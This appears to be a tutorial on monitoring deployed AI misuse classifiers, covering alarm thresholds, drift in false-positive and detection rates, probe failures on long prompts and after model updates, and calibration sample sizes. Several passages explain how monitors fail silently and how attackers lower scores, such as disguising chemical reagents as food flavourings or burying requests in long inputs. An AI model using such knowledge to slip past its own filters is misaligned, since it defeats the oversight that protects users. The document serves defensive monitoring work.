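# Monitoring the health of learned classifiers: detecting drift toward alarm thresholds

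## Scores, thresholds and drift

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from examples. Engineers gather inputs whose correct class they know, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those classes well enough. Banks use learned classifiers to screen payments for fraud, and AI companies use them to screen chatbot conversations for attempted misuse.

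The rule normally stays fixed once the classifier is in service, but the traffic keeps changing as people find new uses for a product and attackers look for wordings that get through. A classifier that worked well in its first month can therefore get worse even if nobody changes it. Monitoring its health means checking, for as long as it is in use, that its error rates stay within the limits its operators set.

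### From a conversation to an alarm

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse filters that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. As the Gemini model processes a prompt, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers. A probe, a very small classifier, takes those lists as input. The simplest probe multiplies each list by a set of learned weights to get one number per token, then averages these numbers over the whole prompt. The rescaled average is the score, and a higher score means the prompt is more likely to be harmful.

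The filter flags an input x when its score s(x) exceeds the alarm threshold τ, and lets it pass otherwise. The scoring function s is learned, while τ is a single number that people choose and can change without retraining.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, built by the AI company Anthropic, that updates its score at every token of a chatbot's reply and cuts the reply off once the score passes the threshold. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers a moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories of harm, along with a true-or-false flag. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. The response to a flag is thus a separate choice, and may be a refusal, a human review or a switch to another model. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down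 public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports such a switch after its writer asked Claude Fable 5 a harmless question, "What is protein?", and tripped the filter.

### Four rates

Flagging that question was a false alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Harmful inputs that it lets through are called missed cases. Each rate is calculated within one class of input, so neither depends on how common harmful inputs are.

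Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and the base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful. When the base rate falls, so does precision. For most safeguards the base rate is tiny. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It compared the problem to medical screening, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000.

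### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful conversations a day, so the base rate of harmful conversations is about 0.1%. The scores of each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless conversations and 4 for harmful ones. The alarm threshold is 2.326.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless scores above the threshold, 1 − Φ(2.326) = 1%. For the harmful conversations, the threshold lies 4 − 2.326 = 1.674 standard deviations below the mean, so the detection rate is Φ(1.674) = 95.3%. Multiplying these rates by the daily traffic gives the daily counts.

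| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful | 953 | 47 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,953 | 990,047 | 1,001,000 |

Precision is 953 / 10,953, or 8.7%. The odds give the same figure. Before scoring, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 1,000. A flag is about 95 times as likely for a harmful conversation as for a harmless one (0.953 against 0.010), so it raises the odds to about 95 to 1,000, which is a probability of 8.7%.

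Roughly eleven in twelve alarms are therefore false, even though the classifier is right about 99% of all conversations. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Refusing 10,000 harmless conversations a day would serve users poorly, but checking them more closely may take little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system in which a first stage that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive second stage, and the whole system refuses only 0.05% of traffic.

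Real scores are seldom normally distributed; the bell curves simplify the arithmetic. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. That leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold, and at a 1% false-positive rate the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Language models prompted to state a probability produce a coarse grid of scores, a problem *ConformalGuard* (2026) deals with in phishing detection. Many inputs share the same score, so a small change in threshold can make the false-positive rate jump. A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that some of the guard models best at telling harmful from harmless content gave less reliable probabilities than one might expect from their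 accuracy.

### Three kinds of shift

The 1% and 95.3% figures depend on both the classifier and its traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set one filter's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. On Anthropic's production traffic, the same kind of filter refused 0.038%. A difference between the inputs on which engineers built or calibrated a classifier and those it now receives is called a distribution shift. In this case, the shift benefited users by reducing the refusal rate.

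Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the data distribution has changed. Let X be the input and Y its true class. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y), and each kind of shift changes one factor in a product while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y | X), the correct answer for any given input, stays the same. The *Distribution Shift* guide for DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. The correct label for a truck is still "truck", but the training data held few foggy pictures.

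Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the members of each class look the same as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of influenza, whose prevalence rises and falls with the seasons.

In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes but the inputs do not, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Dolin and colleagues give the example of a new medical guideline. "Drift" on its own refers more broadly to any movement of a classifier's scores or error rates after deployment.

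Real events often mix all three, as DataEval notes, but the distinction matters because each kind affects the two score curves differently. Pure label shift moves neither curve, so the false-positive rate stays at 1% and the detection rate at 95.3%, but precision and the daily number of missed cases change. Covariate shift can move, widen or reshape either curve. Pure concept drift leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged, because the score depends only on the input and the inputs are the same. For example, if a chatbot's operator bans a topic it used to allow, the distribution of scores will stay the same, but some conversations that used to count as harmless will now be missed cases.

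Different kinds of drift also need different remedies. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that answers only requests on which it is confident enough. Under a label shift that raised out-of-scope requests to 30% of traffic, the precision of its accepted answers fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mix brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, the inputs contained no information for making such a correction. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped when the change was mild, though the system again answered far fewer requests. When the change was more severe, the recalibrated system answered none.

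Scores can also drift without any change in traffic if the model itself is updated. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. After an upgrade, a threshold chosen for the old model is applied to the new model's scores, which may be scaled differently.

### Two dangerous movements

In the worked example, the top 1% of harmless scores lie above the threshold and the bottom 4.7% of harmful scores lie below it. If harmless scores drift upward, ordinary users set off more alarms. This drift shrinks the headroom, which is the distance between the threshold and a chosen high percentile of harmless scores. If harmful scores drift downward, more attacks get through. Either drift can multiply the errors while the average score moves by only a fraction of a standard deviation.

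Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, largely because a harmful request supplies only a handful of tokens to an average taken over hundreds of thousands. Meanwhile, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic fell from 1.05% to 0.5%, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have concluded that the filter had improved.

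Another probe in the same test combined the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt instead of averaging. The highest of a million scores tends to exceed the highest of a thousand, even when nothing harmful is present. This probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.1% on short traffic to 82.1% on long traffic, though it missed none of the long attacks.

These prompts were synthetic, and the team compared short and long prompts at one point in time, so the figures measure how far a shift can move scores, not how fast drift occurs in practice. The damage was also avoidable, since the probe that the team selected for further work had a false-positive rate of 1.2% on long traffic and missed 3.0% of long attacks. That probe takes averages over short windows of text and keeps the highest.

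Attackers also deliberately lower the scores of harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got a chatbot to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. A classifier that scored only the reply, without the question, had little evidence that the reply was harmful.

### Alarms about inputs and alarms about the classifier

The classifier raises an alarm about a conversation when that conversation scores above 2.326. A health alarm instead warns that the classifier itself may no longer meet its error limits. A process called a health monitor raises health alarms, usually by comparing recent scores with a reference sample, which is a set of inputs and scores stored from a period when the classifier was known to work.

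DataEval similarly separates the two tasks. Its out-of-distribution detectors judge single inputs and its drift detectors judge whole batches, and a batch can pass as normal while it contains a few very strange inputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, likewise treats functionality monitoring (whether a system continues to work as intended) separately from security monitoring (attacks and misuse), and lists drift detection among the unsolved problems in functionality monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

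Counting the classifier's alarms is a poor substitute for a health monitor, because attacks and drift can raise the count by the same amount. If daily flags in the worked example rose from 10,953 to 12,000, the cause might be a wave of attacks, which the classifier is catching as it should, or a slight rise in the scores of harmless inputs.

### Why the failure is silent

Operators can notice a crashed filter more easily than a drifted one. When OpenAI's moderation service cannot complete a check, the response can contain an error in place of the scores, and the developer's program can stop there. A drifted classifier still returns a well-formed score for every input on time, and the score itself doesn't show that its relation to harm has changed.

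Only correct labels would reveal a drop in a classifier's accuracy, and they tend to arrive late or never. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until those labels arrive, so periodic offline checks may not find the fault for days or weeks.

Missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms. A user whose harmless question is refused may complain, but an attacker whose request succeeds has no reason to report it. In the worked example, the 47 daily misses are spread among 990,047 unflagged conversations, about one in 21,000. The flag count is little help, because even if the classifier stopped catching harmful conversations altogether, daily flags would fall only from 10,953 to 10,000, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

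Changes to a model behind someone else's service can also go unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which catalogues measurement failures in AI systems, describes how developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 found that its behaviour had changed with no announced update. No production alert fired, and the change came to light through posts on a developer forum about a week after it began.

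## How drift changes false alarms and missed cases

On an ordinary day, the classifier in the worked example flags 10,953 conversations and misses 47 harmful ones. Suppose the harmless scores rise by 0.5, half a standard deviation, while the threshold stays at 2.326. The threshold is then 1.826 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(1.826) = 3.4%. About 33,900 harmless conversations a day set off alarms, up from 10,000. The classifier still catches 953 harmful ones, but precision falls from 8.7% to 2.7%. A reviewer must read about 37 flagged conversations to find a harmful one, up from 11 or 12.

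If the harmful scores instead fall by 1, their mean drops from 4 to 3 and the detection rate is Φ(3 − 2.326) = 75%. Missed cases rise from 47 a day to 250, yet total alarms fall only from 10,953 to 10,750.

| | No drift | Harmless scores up 0.5 | Harmful scores down 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Detection rate | 95.3% | 95.3% | 75.0% |
| False alarms a day | 10,000 | 33,900 | 10,000 |
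| Missed cases a day | 47 | 47 | 250 |
| Total alarms a day | 10,953 | about 34,850 | 10,750 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |

An upward shift of half a standard deviation more than triples the false alarms because the threshold sits far out in the tail of the curve for harmless conversations, where few score above it but many score just below. Another shift of the same size would raise the false-positive rate to 9.2%.

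The daily number of alarms makes a rise in harmless scores easy to notice, but not a fall in harmful ones. The 203 missing alarms are less than 2% of the daily count, and a day with 2% fewer users would produce about the same drop. If harmless scores rose by 0.01 at the same time, the extra false alarms would outnumber the missing ones. The average score over all conversations would fall by only 0.001, so it is no better as a warning.

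Several kinds of event can move the scores, and they differ in which curve they move and in how suddenly.

### A changed population

The overall false-positive rate is an average over many kinds of harmless input, and some kinds score higher than others. Suppose 5% of the harmless conversations in the example come from biology students, whose false-positive rate is 10.5%, while everyone else's is 0.5%. The overall rate is 1%. If the students' share grows to 15% before an exam, the overall rate doubles to 2%, even though each conversation's score stays the same. For the same reason, a threshold set on curated test data can fail on the first day of real traffic.

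Hospitals went through a sudden change of this kind early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020. They applied the same alert threshold at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

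Three weeks before that date, the hospitals had 10,159 patients, and the model raised 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 35% fewer patients (6,634), but the model raised 43% more alerts (1,363 a day). The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

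Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients. That explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who scored higher than the earlier ones. Many of these patients may have been in danger. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it shows that alerts increased but not how many were false.

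Later work did measure accuracy, and the results depended on the measure used. One common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input (or sick patient) scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless (or healthy) one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, it can barely change even when errors increase sharply at the one threshold an operator uses. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery, which happens in about 1% of cases. In the first wave of the pandemic, the trade-off between precision and recall got drastically worse, while the AUC of some of the models hardly moved. The study covers one hospital and a small number of pandemic patients, but the worked example shows the same pattern. When harmful scores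 fall by 1, missed cases multiply by five, while the AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.983.

Drift without a pandemic tends to be slower. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, review a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predict deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. They also describe seven models of acute kidney injury that, over nine years, kept ranking patients about as well as before while their predicted probabilities moved away from the actual rates of injury. If a hospital had acted on every predicted risk above, say, 20%, the group of patients it treated would have slowly changed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* separates this slower drift from the faster drift of the pandemic by measuring an algorithm that the US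 Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide, first from 2016 to 2018 and again from 2019 to 2020.

The mix of patients can also change from hour to hour within one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covered 31,951 hospital stays and found that 13.6% of the predictions made in a patient's first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7–2.9% of later ones. A rush of new admissions would therefore raise the alert rate even if the patients were no sicker than usual. The model caught 62% of sepsis cases and already produced six false alerts for every true one, so staff had little capacity for more false alerts.

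### Longer inputs

The same users can start sending longer inputs, for example when a chatbot's maker raises the length limit and programmers start pasting in whole code repositories. The Google DeepMind study of misuse filters for Gemini measured how longer inputs affect an activation probe.

A probe takes activations as input, which are lists of numbers the model computes for each token. Kramár and colleagues took them from a layer halfway through the model. Gemini computes these numbers anyway to answer, so the only extra work is the probe's own small calculation. Their best probes were about as accurate as a separate Gemini model prompted to classify, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

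The team trained most of its probes on short prompts only. A million-token prompt produces so many activations that those from a full training set do not fit in the processors' memory, and the probe the team did train on long prompts cost 22 times as much to train. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000.

Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the scores of a short harmful request. A harmful request of 50 tokens, each scoring 10 points above the background, raises the average by 5 points in a 100-token prompt but by less than 0.001 points in a 900,000-token prompt.

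Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but raises the false alarm rate. If each harmless token has a probability p of crossing the alarm threshold, and tokens are independent, a prompt of n harmless tokens sets off a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, that is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Real tokens are not independent, but longer prompts still have a higher chance of a false alarm.

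Kramár and colleagues compared several ways to combine token scores into a single score. An exponential moving average weights recent tokens most heavily, and its highest value becomes the score. An attention probe averages the scores with weights that depend on the tokens. The team's own MultiMax design adds up the highest token score from each of several parallel scoring units, called heads. Its rolling-means design takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which prevents one odd token from setting off an alarm by itself and a long prompt from diluting a short attack.

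The team also used AlphaEvolve on the problem. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that perform best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at one that also keeps extreme values instead of averaging.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
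|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The seven probes perform similarly on short attacks, so a test on short prompts would not reveal that two of them miss nearly all long attacks. The two attention probes differ only in their training data, so the 87.9% miss rate comes from that data rather than from an inability of the design to handle long prompts. The rolling-means probe had error rates on long prompts similar to those of the better attention probe, without the extra training. AlphaEvolve's result is a less strict test because its search used some long prompts to rank candidate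 designs.

The ranking among the best designs is uncertain. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. When they resampled those runs, the rolling-means probe beat the plain-average and attention probes over 99% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time. Classifiers other than probes can also miss attacks in long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model prompted to judge the same inputs, missed 55.4% of the long attacks.

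A better way of combining tokens did not eliminate errors. Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, along with harmless conversations about security that resemble them. The rolling-means probe missed 26.3% of the malicious conversations and flagged 11.5% of the harmless ones. Training on long prompts reduced the attention probe's miss rate only somewhat, from 35.9% to 29.3%. The moving-average probe missed only 5.4% of the malicious conversations but flagged 75.4% of the harmless ones.

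The training set contained 1,928 short attacks and only 41 multi-turn ones. A probe's design determines how it combines the numbers for individual tokens, but it has to learn from examples what a slowly escalating conversation looks like. The team concluded that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to work across many kinds of input. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter that works on longer prompts will still work after the next change in how people use the product.

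### An update to the model underneath

A probe depends on the activations of one particular model, which developers update regularly. A linear probe measures how far each activation lies along one fixed direction. If an update moves the activations, harmful and harmless prompts may still form separate groups, but along a different direction.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after real updates to the models. The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish prompts a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its numbers at lower precision to reduce computation. Others fine-tuned it, training it further on new examples. With different layers and training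 samples, there were 2,520 combinations of probe and update.

The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of combinations after quantization and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning, depending on the fine-tuning method. In nearly 14% of the fine-tuning combinations, it ended below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. Large drops were most common for the personal information probes, occurring in 57% of all combinations, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for the refusal task.

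The AUC again understates how much detection worsens at a strict threshold. Across all the updates, the median AUC of the harmful-prompt probes fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false-positive rate their detection rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so in most cases the update had moved the information rather than destroyed it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports a smaller recovery. As a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at every checkpoint still fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. These probes tracked information in the prompt, not harm, so the proportion may be different for a safety filter.

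Studies also disagree about which probes remain reliable after updates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* confirms that fine-tuning does much more damage than quantization. However, it reports a drop of 8.1 points on the same collection of test prompts where Duan's probes had been most stable, after fine-tuning one of Duan's two models on only 256 examples of refusals. The effect evidently depends on the details of the update, so a probe's stability after one update may not predict how it will perform after later ones.

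In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a simulated update to test whether a failing classifier becomes less confident. They took 10,000 reader comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and converted each into an embedding, the list of numbers that a language model produces at the last token. They trained a simple classifier to separate the toxic comments from the rest, froze it, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings of the test comments.

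The classifier's AUC fell by less than 5% at noise settings below 0.01, but by 0.028 it had dropped from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

Such a classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes. Noise can push an input far across that boundary, and the classifier then gives a wrong answer as confidently as it used to give the right one. Monitoring average confidence would have shown only a 14% drop when the classifier had stopped working.

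The noise Sahoo and colleagues added was much larger than they describe. They call a setting of 0.02 a 2% disturbance, or about one degree of rotation, but their formula adds noise of that size separately to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. For an embedding of length 1, the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which rotates the embedding by roughly 31 degrees.

They report that the AUC also fell to about chance when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because in a linear classifier the added vector changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, so it should barely affect their ranking, which determines the AUC.

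They caution that real updates may move embeddings differently from the simulated ones, and Duan's real updates were far milder, with a median AUC loss of 0.04 to 0.06 after fine-tuning. The simulation is good evidence that confidence can stay high while accuracy disappears, but it doesn't measure how often real updates cause this.

### A changed policy

When an operator bans a topic it used to allow, missed cases rise even though the scores don't change. Suppose the topic accounts for 1,000 conversations a day, which score like other harmless conversations. The classifier raises the same 10,953 alarms as before, but catches only about 10 of the newly banned conversations, because it flags 1% of conversations that score this way. Missed cases rise from 47 to 1,037 a day, and the detection rate drops from 95.3% to 48%. A more permissive policy instead turns correct alarms into false ones.

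Operators usually respond to a stricter policy with stricter filters, which reduce missed cases but increase false alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached the "High" level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework, which requires additional safeguards at that level. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* guide, classifiers check for signs of suspicious cyber activity and route risky traffic to an older, less capable model.

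Security professionals test systems with many of the same techniques that attackers use. According to the guide, the filters may flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, and affected users can regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI expected the filters to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no error rates from before and after the change, so the case shows that it expected false alarms from the stricter policy, but not how many there were.

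### Faults in the input pipeline

A classifier receives its inputs from other software, which collects the data, cuts it to length and converts it to the classifier's input format. A fault in that software can change every score even when the users, the policy and the classifier's weights stay the same.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, published a detailed account of such a fault (Cloudflare, 2025). Its bot-detection model scores every request on its network, and website owners can block requests by score. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it considers. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

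On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that builds the feature file then began to return duplicate rows. The model normally uses about 60 features, but the file grew to more than 200. The software that loads the file had a fixed limit of 200.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic-handling software at the time. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version reported no error but gave every request a bot score of zero. A low score indicates a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away many human visitors.

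Engineers took hours to find the cause, even with error pages showing. At first, only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers suspected an attack. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and a correct file went out to the whole network at 14:30.

The older version's behaviour is more worrying for anyone who runs a safeguard, because a made-up score looks like a real one. Something similar can happen when a language model acts as the classifier and runs out of tokens before it gives a verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* found that some programs record the empty reply as a default score. Whether a default score causes false alarms or missed cases depends on which end of the scale means harm. In the worked example a high score means harm,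 so a fault that set every score to zero would let all 1,000 harmful conversations through each day.

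## Setting the threshold and recording a healthy baseline

The threshold of 2.326 in the worked example came from a formula, because the harmless scores there follow a known bell curve. The operator of a real classifier does not know the curve and must estimate the threshold from a sample. The work has five steps:

1. Fix a false-positive budget, the largest share of harmless inputs that the classifier may flag.
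2. Collect harmless inputs that resemble the traffic the classifier will receive in service.
3. Score them, and choose the threshold that leaves the budgeted share of scores above it.
4. Measure the error rates at that threshold on separate data.
5. Store the scores as a reference sample, along with the classifier's version and settings.

### The false-positive budget

Operators usually set the threshold by capping the false positive rate, because harmless inputs are plentiful, while harmful ones are scarce and keep changing. Statisticians call the general approach Neyman–Pearson classification, in which one error rate is capped and the other is made as low as the cap allows. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a calibration method from the security group Cisco AI Defense that uses only harmless inputs. Berlin argues against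 a precision target because no one has a good estimate of how common attacks are.

The right budget depends on what happens after an alarm. *Gate AI* (2026), a security product's evaluation of itself, uses 1%. Operators report that above roughly this rate, users start to ignore or bypass the detector. In the worked example, 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day, far more than a small team of people could review. A budget of 0.01% would cut them to 100 a day, but it would also raise the threshold to 3.72 and lower the detection rate from 95.3% to 61%. One classifier can also serve several budgets at once. Berlin gives the example of a policy that blocks at 0.1%, alerts at 1% and escalates at 10%.

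When several detectors can each trigger the same response, the limit on false alarms has to apply to all of them together. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud test for AI agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of harmless actions, together sent 47% of those actions to review. Independent detectors would have sent 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%. The benchmark's guard therefore applies its threshold to a single combined score.

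### Harmless traffic that resembles real use

A curated set of harmless prompts is easy to obtain but can give a badly wrong threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the error for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. They tested five detectors on four open chat models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals as it processes a prompt, and the fifth, included for comparison, flags text with improbable sequences of words.

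For each combination of detector and chat model, the researchers set the threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction collection. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 prompts from each of two collections of real users' prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. The detector they studied most closely, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half harmless and half malicious. Its false-positive rate on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%.

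The team calculated that chance in a sample as small as 200 prompts could explain false-positive rates only up to about 9%, and most of the combinations were above that. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate than calibrating it on Dolly, so the problem was the kind of prompt, not the sample size. Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, which puts the threshold too low. MTK's stored harmless examples also include 300 from Dolly, which may make it score other Dolly prompts as unusually safe.

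Thresholds carried over better between the two real-user collections, though not perfectly. The best data for setting a threshold is therefore the operator's own traffic. A new classifier can score this traffic for a few weeks before anyone acts on its alarms.

Live traffic contains some harmful conversations, which push the threshold up. If the operator in the worked example took the top 1% of all scores without removing the harmful ones, the threshold would be 2.36 instead of 2.326. The false-positive rate would be 0.91% and the detection rate 94.9%, a small loss. The loss is much larger with a budget of 0.1%, which equals the base rate of harmful conversations. Harmful conversations would then account for most of the permitted alarms, and the detection rate would be 71% instead of the 82% that a clean sample would give. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) proves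 that mislabelled examples of this sort make the standard threshold too strict, and derives a correction for operators who can estimate how many labels are wrong.

Each item in the sample should match the unit on which the classifier raises an alarm. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for groups of AI agents that scout a web service together while each agent looks harmless. The detector updates its score repeatedly during a stream of requests, so the researchers calibrated it on the highest score in each complete harmless stream. A filter that scores a chatbot's reply at every token needs to be calibrated the same way, because each token adds another chance of a false alarm.

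### The matching quantile

Let C be the set of harmless inputs, s(x) the score of input x, and α the budget. The threshold is the empirical quantile

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}),

the value that a share α of the sample's scores exceed. To find it, the operator sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

*SwarmReconGuard* used 299 harmless streams and a 1% budget, so k = 297 and the threshold was the third-highest score. The 299 scores leave 300 gaps on the number line, and a new harmless stream from the same source is equally likely to score in any of them. Three of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the stream has a 1% chance of exceeding it. The n + 1 in the formula matters little for larger samples. For a 0.1% budget and 50,000 examples, Berlin found that a similar refinement changes the estimated rate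 by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling error is about 28%.

Tied scores can make a false-positive budget unattainable. In Berlin's test on credit card payments, 24 of 59,706 legitimate payments shared the highest score, so the lowest false-positive rate above zero was 24 / 59,706 = 0.04%. With ties, it also matters whether the program flags only scores above the threshold or also scores equal to it.

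### Sampling error

A different sample of harmless inputs would have given a different threshold. If the true false-positive rate at a given threshold is p, the rate measured on n independent examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

To keep the error within h in about 95% of samples (two standard errors), the operator needs n = 4p(1 − p) / h² harmless examples. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² = 9,900 examples. About 99 of them will score above the threshold, and the estimate's relative precision depends mainly on that count. In the worked example, this margin of error leaves the expected number of false alarms between 8,000 and 12,000 a day.

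Berlin gives a shorter rule for small rates, n ≈ 4 / (r²p), where n is the number of examples, p is the rate, and r is the permitted error as a fraction of that rate. With r fixed, a rate one-tenth as large requires ten times as many examples.

| Budget | False alarms a day in the worked example | Examples for ±50% | Examples for ±25% | Examples for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
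| 0.1% | 1,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, observed this error directly. Their detector looks for a statistical mark hidden in model-generated text. They randomly split 1,000 unmarked texts into groups of 200 and 800, set a threshold for 5% false positives on one group, and measured the rate on the other. Over 20 splits, the rate ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points, compared with about 1.7 from the formula.

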